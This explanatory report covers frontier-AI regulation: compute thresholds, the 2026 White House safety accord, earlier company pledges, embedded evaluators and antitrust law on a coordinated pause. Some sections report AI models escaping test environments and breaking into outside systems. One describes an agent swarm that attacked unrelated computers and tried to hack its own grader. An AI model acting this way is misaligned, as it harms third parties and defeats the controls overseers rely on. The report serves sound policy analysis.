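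### Whether the rules keep out rivals

Some critics also accuse large developers of wanting regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Vipra and Korinek's point about fixed compliance costs gives the charge some economic basis.

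Supporters reply that the thresholds exempt small developers, and this is true of the state laws. A company whose models stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under these laws, however much it earns. Above that line but below $500 million in revenue, it has to publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework or, in Illinois, an audit. California's law achieves its legislators' stated aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

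Compliance still takes a larger share of revenue from a company that has just crossed the threshold. If the framework, reports and audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 1 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.04 percent from one earning $13 billion. This puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but $5 million is tiny next to the billions of dollars a new entrant needs for computing power.

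The reply works less well in Europe, where the rules have no revenue test. Epoch AI estimates that a model from Mistral, a French developer much smaller than the American leaders, exceeded 10²⁵ operations in 2024. Approval regulation would also be a heavier burden, because a newcomer couldn't earn anything from a model while waiting for permission, while an established rival could keep selling its previous one.

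### What the thresholds miss

Training computation is a poor and worsening measure of danger, but it appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb puts a model's training computation at six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's presumption would therefore cover GPT-4 but not V3, even though V3 far outperformed it.

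The gap grows as training becomes more efficient. At the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, about 27 months from now a developer could use a tenth of the computation to match a model that takes just over 10²⁶ operations to train today. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. New York's original bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but the final definition does not mention them. The thresholds also do not count the computation a model uses after training, when it spends longer on a hard problem or works with copies of itself.

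California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold and adds the revenue test. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need another law.

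The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. In California and New York, the start-up would have to report a critical safety incident, but the fines in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so it could fail to report the incident without risking a fine.

The EU's law deals with these problems best, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

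A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also enlarge the group to regulate. Even the current thresholds will cover many more models as companies use more computing power. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A threshold that moved with the frontier, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But it would stop covering a model once others had grown much larger, even if that model was still as dangerous as when it was released.

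## The White House accord of September 2026 and earlier company pledges

Companies can make promises much faster than laws take effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, less than three weeks after Amodei proposed outside evaluators at every frontier developer and a slower pace of development. The accord's title is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026).

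### What the six companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). All five American developers in the table of leading companies signed, as did their main chip supplier, but none of the Chinese developers in the table did.

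The text fits on a single page. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems,
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems,
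3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls for itself, and
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies included hacking because it had already happened. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

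The accord sets no deadlines or penalties, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. It doesn't specify who may audit the companies or how often, and it doesn't require them to publish the findings. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The companies probably agreed quickly because they gave up little. They had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), though these had not always worked. An OpenAI model had bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models started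 breaking into other organisations' computers. The accord tells companies to "empower" a safety team but does not tell them to let it block a release.

### A settlement or a start

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." He also planned a committee of about ten people and an official to oversee the effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*. But Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. A company that breaks a moral commitment risks its reputation only if outsiders find out.

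Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu says this treated the accord as "mission accomplished." Amodei called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." Zuckerberg, who had kept his distance from calls for a slowdown, also called it a start, so the phrase didn't commit anyone to any particular next step.

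Amodei's view became clearer in November, when he proposed legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) compares the accord to his own plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. He writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." This reading is generous, because an auditor who visits once a year and sees only what the company provides would satisfy the accord's third layer.

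The federal government has other ways to influence releases. In June 2026, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. In August, several companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. The administration decided not to publish it, as Fortune (2026) reported, so much of the industry didn't know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. A small group of companies can agree on such terms privately, but smaller developers then have to work under rules they can't read.

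### The 2023 White House commitments

The Biden administration had obtained a longer list of promises three years earlier. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments: to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish each model's capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

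In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about what the companies had done. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

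The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to sell the models.

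The scores depend on disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Other scores are too high. Most companies got full marks for labelling audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell what companies would have done without the commitments. Nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, and the researchers recommend that companies publish an account of their actions six months after making such promises, which the 2026 accord doesn't require.

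### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

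*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 signatories, 12 of which had published frameworks. The other six, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not met this part of the commitment, which was the simplest and could be checked by anyone.

The published frameworks were mostly weak. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and didn't make clear who would decide. The standard is deliberately high, since those industries have had decades to develop their practices. The scoring also involves judgment,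 and Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 of the United Arab Emirates write its framework, which came third.

These scores measure what the companies promised. There is less evidence on whether they kept their promises. In one case, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version of the framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

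| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 | at least 18 | 6 |
| Deadline | none | February 2025 | none |
| Promise to hold back a model | no | yes, if the risk is intolerable | no |
| Independent audit of safety controls | no | no | yes |
| Penalty | none | none | none |
| Later score | 53% on average, for conduct | 18% at the median, for the frameworks | – |

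### Whether more signatories weakened the pledges

The Seoul commitments had the most signatories and included the only promise to hold back a dangerous model. The six companies that signed the 2026 accord promised less on that point, although they went further on independent audits. The three pledges don't support the idea that a small group will agree to more, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and governments drafted them in different political circumstances.

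The 2023 commitments offer a closer comparison because the group grew while the list of promises stayed the same. The government had agreed the list with seven companies before it brought in others, so the newcomers could not weaken it. The only change was to which models the commitments covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than any yet released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The commitments could therefore cover new models from companies behind the frontier.

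Compliance was worse among companies that joined later. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. However, the September group included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business is not building frontier models, and some of the commitments hardly applied to them. Inflection, a start-up in the July group, scored only 37 percent. The other six averaged 74 percent, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. The type of company that signed probably affected compliance more than the number of signatories did.

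The 2026 group's record is better than most, but uneven. The table gives its members' scores in both studies. The last column, risk governance, is closest to the content of the accord and includes audits, board oversight and who makes safety decisions.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Safety framework, overall | Safety framework, governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 49% |
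| Google | 77% | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 15% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 16% |

In the market experiments, people often kept non-binding promises, but they could see after every round whether the others had kept theirs. The companies that signed these pledges mostly couldn't check whether the others were keeping them. Six companies are few enough for each to follow what the others disclose, but the accord doesn't require them to disclose anything.

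### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before the accord. Amodei proposed in September that these evaluators verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

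OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. No recent model has led the market for much more than three months, so a report delayed that long might describe a model that customers had already stopped using.

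The accord doesn't require auditors to work inside a company, so Google, Meta and xAI can comply without embedding evaluators. Rugaber and colleagues quote Zuckerberg as saying that the companies' boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors." Before they signed, Google, Meta and xAI had the lowest governance scores of the six companies. If they carry out all four layers, the accord will change them more than it changes Anthropic or OpenAI, which moved first on embedded evaluators.

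### Examiners without penalties

Twelve days before the accord, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He argues that these supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and that monitoring fails without that threat.

Pay is the other part of Karpf's argument. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators have the same skills as the people they sit beside but earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in Anthropic. Karpf thinks such evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company Enron's false accounts, than like bank examiners since 2008.

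The Enron example also counts against part of his argument. US law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but its auditor, Andersen, wasn't independent because it also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Bank examiners had legal powers too, and they weren't always effective. A legal requirement can keep evaluators inside a company, but it doesn't ensure that they are independent or willing to confront the company.

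Karpf is more convincing about what happens after an evaluator finds something wrong. Under the accord, the finding goes to a committee of the company's own board. If the board does nothing, the evaluator can only publish the finding, subject to whatever redactions the company can demand. The company can also end the arrangement.

Having few developers makes evaluators more dependent on the companies. METR works at both leading developers, so a dispute with either could end its access to half of the top of the field. If there were sixty comparable developers, losing access to one would matter much less. The companies depend on METR too, because expelling a well-known evaluator would attract attention, but they could replace it with a less demanding one and still comply with the accord.

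California's law partly fills the gap because it makes a promise of an outside audit enforceable once a company puts it in its published safety framework. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. Khan argues that the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Trump seems less interested in that approach. After the signing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

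### Competition for staff and customers

Amodei's answer to the question of discipline is a "Race to the Top," in which one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and its rivals copy it because they compete for the same recruits. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

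OpenAI's agreements fit this account, since they came about a month after Anthropic's announcement and covered more organisations. But they also followed a series of embarrassing security failures, a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in and the accord, any of which could have prompted them. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own recollection, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes its rivals safer.

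The safety frameworks provide a better test, because companies can read and copy one another's. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median and well above Anthropic's 34 percent. On governance, it would score 75 percent, against a median of 20. More than a year after Seoul, most companies still lacked many of their rivals' good practices, even those that required no new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits.

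Companies can also copy one another's worse practices. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one developer releases a dangerous model, the others can argue that releasing a similar model adds little risk. Standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

Good practices can help a company compete for staff and customers only if those people know about them. Published evaluator reports would help, especially if they listed practices that a recruit could compare across five or six employers. But customers may still prefer a more capable model to a better audited one, and many of the people an accident would harm are neither customers nor potential employees.

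This kind of competition probably works best for practices that rivals can copy without losing much, such as Anthropic's decision to give six evaluators a desk. A rival that copied a slowdown could lose its place at the frontier. Amodei admits that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

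## The proposal to slow down together and the antitrust suit against it

A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind, so people who want slower progress have asked the leading developers to slow down together. Doing so may be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to supply less. On September 12, 2026, leaders of four AI companies spoke publicly in favour of a slower pace, and customers sued the companies six days later.

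### From the employees' letter to the lawsuit

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning deliberately limiting how fast it goes. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports. Anthropic had already written that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

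The Hugging Face incident made the question more urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked computers unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a personal forecast, though he could point to milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

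His other reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

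1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access to its work. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei knew that agreeing on limits could break antitrust law, and he suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the day the essay appeared.

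Altman also welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. He wrote this two days after the essay, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

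### What the customers allege

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on September 18. They live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, leaving subscribers with less for their money. They want a jury trial, a court order against the agreement and treble damages, or three times their proven losses.

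The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Stan explains that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

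The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies determine how safe it is. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself and to ask for regulation or an exemption. US law protects such requests even when competitors make them together. The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint."

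The plaintiffs' hardest task may be proving that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by telephone and internet customers because they had described companies behaving alike without giving enough reason to think that the companies had agreed to it. Public praise for an essay is more than parallel behaviour, but none of the quoted replies specified how much anyone would slow down, or when. Lehane's statement is better evidence of contact between the companies, but he named only three of the four defendants, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

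Harm is also hard to measure, because a court would have to compare the models on sale with models that nobody built. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less for a year, each subscriber would lose $12, or $36 after damages are trebled, and ten million subscribers could claim $360 million. But OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November will make it harder to argue that progress slowed much.

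No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the court has not yet tested the allegations of an agreement or of harm.

### How US law treats an agreement to hold back

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade." Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts ask whether the restraint is unreasonable. They usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A few kinds of agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

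A joint pause looks like a limit on output. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court considered limits on how many college football games could be televised. The Court wrote that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high." It applied the rule of reason instead, because college teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. It still ruled against the NCAA.

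AI companies can build and sell models without any such agreement, so the reasoning that spared the NCAA from automatic condemnation under the per se rule doesn't fit them well. Felstead's earlier and longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), adds that courts may also avoid the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar to them, as a pause that starts when a model fails a danger test certainly is.

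Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and competitors could not overrule that decision.

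Felstead thinks that a court might treat AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not part of any sale. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The possible scale of an AI disaster is a better distinction. So is the narrowness of a pause tied to specific test results, because the engineers had banned bidding on simple projects as well as dangerous ones.

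A company's lawyers have reason to advise caution even if they expect to win. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases, so a favourable administration in Washington can't rule out years of litigation.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how a pause might operate in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead summarises their scheme in five steps:

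1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing or releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

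Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what obliges the companies to pause. The table ranks them by antitrust risk, following Felstead's analysis.

| Version | What obliges a developer to pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None | A government has to act first |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low | Rivals may carry on |
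| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend than a direct agreement | The contracts still link one company's output to another's test results |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High | A court may condemn it without hearing the reasons |

Developers that stop because a law orders them to are not conspiring, and neither is a company that pauses entirely by its own choice. OpenAI chose to pause in September 2026, when it halted training of its most capable models after a security failure. But a voluntary pause leaves rivals free to continue, and Felstead notes that no lab stopped training in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all of them to.

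With a mutual auditor, each developer hires the same outside body, which tests everyone's models and tells all its clients to stop similar work when one model fails. The developers make no promises to one another. Six developers would need six contracts with the auditor, instead of 15 contracts between pairs of developers. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

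Courts can treat separate contracts as parts of one conspiracy, so signing separately is not a reliable defence. Five large publishers each signed a separate contract with Apple for selling e-books, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a conspiracy to raise prices. Such a plan is easier to organise in a small industry and easier for a plaintiff to piece together.

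A direct pausing agreement carries the most antitrust risk, because developers would promise one another to cut back research and supply. OpenAI comes close to offering such an agreement in its Charter, where it promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that nears building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance. The arrangement might then count as an agreement to restrict output. The Charter is too vague for anyone to know when this would happen.

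### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

For a pause to work, each developer must know that its rivals have promised to stop, when they have to stop, whether they have stopped and what will happen if they start again. The same features establish that competitors have an agreement and what its terms are, a problem Felstead calls "the real quagmire."

A signed commitment gives developers some confidence in one another, but it is also the evidence of agreement that a plaintiff under section 1 needs. Notification lets all the companies stop at the same time, but it gives each one sensitive information about a rival's unreleased model, and exchanging such information can itself raise antitrust concerns. Verification creates a record of who complied and when. Penalties discourage cheating, but price-fixing cartels also punish cheating, and a penalty clause suggests that the companies meant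 their promises to bind.

The exchange of public statements on September 12 had almost none of these features, which makes an agreement harder to prove in court but also makes the statements less likely to slow anyone down. A detailed contract would be more likely to slow developers down, but it would be easier to prove in court and might not be enforceable. US courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so a developer that signed one could be sued by its customers and still be unable to sue a rival that broke it.

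Having few developers makes the legal problem worse, because any agreement among them covers more of the market. Under federal guidelines in force from 2000 to 2024, the antitrust agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, unless it was illegal per se. If all companies had equal market shares, twelve out of sixty could have worked together within that limit, but no two out of six could have. Yet a pause by twelve out of sixty would leave 48 still racing, so collaborations within the limit would have done little to slow an industry.

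Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Companies might agree to it for this reason, which also makes antitrust lawyers suspicious. If all the main suppliers slow down equally, each keeps its position, and customers can't punish one by switching to another.

A merger is not illegal per se, and the parts of a single company can't conspire with one another under section 1. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore slow down freely if they were one company, although the authorities would probably try to block the merger because it would reduce competition. A law that strictly prohibits joint restraint but judges mergers case by case gives companies some reason to merge, even though a merger is more permanent than an agreement to slow down.

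### Whether the companies need an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is a barrier against competitors, so the administration's phrase implies that the companies wanted protection from rivals and were presenting it as a safety measure. In his essay, Amodei had asked for something narrower.

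The companies also had opponents in Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" from antitrust law, Huamani reports. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition.

Someone apparently speaking for Anthropic answered the moat charge in a social media post archived by The Code, arguing that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models and so help the companies that are catching up. The arithmetic supports this. If the leaders halved their recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a developer seven points behind that kept gaining 14 points a year would catch up in one year.

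The charge is stronger against a broad exemption than against this form of pacing. Once companies can discuss their research schedules without legal risk, they may also be able to discuss prices, customers or how to keep newcomers out. An exemption would need to specify which subjects they may discuss and who may attend, and smaller developers would have reason to want to be included.

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E is friendlier to the companies but also thinks the debate has overstated their need for a waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

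Much safety cooperation doesn't restrict output. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Companies can also share accident reports, develop common tests or pool computing power for safety research. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason to such projects, and a company could show that they improved its products. A pause is the difficult case, and an exemption for every kind of safety work would cover much more than a pause.

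In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those quoted opposed a formal exemption, but several wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, saying the leading developers had shown that they would not make safety their priority on their own.

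The experts disagreed about whether existing law is enough. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, replied that agencies and courts should not balance lost competition against safety, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite companies to use many other social goals the same way. The panel's answers are short and anonymous, so they show which way opinion leans more clearly than the reasons for it. But the lack of support for an exemption is notable in a publication from a business lobby.

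### What each remedy would protect

The remedies differ in how far they protect a company, and in who has to act.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Whether it could cover a joint pause | Protection from private and state suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | The Justice Department and the FTC | Possibly | None, though courts may find them persuasive |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department, at the companies' request | Only the plan the companies describe | None |
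| Standards body | The companies | Doubtful | Limited, and mainly for the body itself |
| Narrow exemption | Congress | Yes, if Congress includes it | As much as Congress grants |
| Law that orders a pause | Congress, or perhaps a state | Yes | Strong, for conduct the law requires |

Guidelines would be the easiest to change. The agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026. Felstead has suggested in Lawfare that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the agencies that collaboration on AI can help consumers, and that the question is whether it restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. A joint pause would restrict output and hold back innovation by design, so it would have difficulty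 passing even this relatively permissive test.

A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. One member of the Chamber's panel wanted "prompt (!)" replies, since a slow answer could arrive after the models were obsolete. A letter would reassure companies about only one agency, and the subscribers in *Buist* could still sue.

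A standards body could develop tests for dangerous AI in the open, with members from universities and smaller companies. A 2004 law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to such a body's standards work, and can limit it to paying actual damages instead of triple. The law does not extend this protection to the companies taking part. Still, a shared test is easier to defend than a shared decision to stop work.

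Standards bodies can also serve the interests of their members. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The manufacturers argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but a jury found that they had restrained trade, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A standard that only the largest AI companies could meet might raise the same suspicion, even if those companies sincerely believed in it.

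Congress has passed narrow exemptions before. A 2015 cybersecurity law allowed companies to share information about computer threats without breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives companies that take part a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A pause exemption would be harder to justify to customers than either of these, because companies would be coordinating to do less instead of more.

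Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop at set capability thresholds. It would remove the need for an agreement, and it could also bind a company that had refused to join one. The draft SAFE AI Act, which would let a regulator limit the growth of capabilities, is a law of this kind. But such a law has to define the thresholds, and in June Felstead saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon. Until it does, the companies' lawyers may have to tell them to keep their promises vague.

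### The position in Europe

An exemption in the United States would not protect the companies from European Union competition law, which applies to foreign companies when their agreements affect the EU market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It specifically lists limits on production and "technical development," so it seems to cover a joint slowdown. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

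However, European law has no equivalent of the American per se rule, which excludes every justification. Companies can defend even a serious restriction, but they must prove that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

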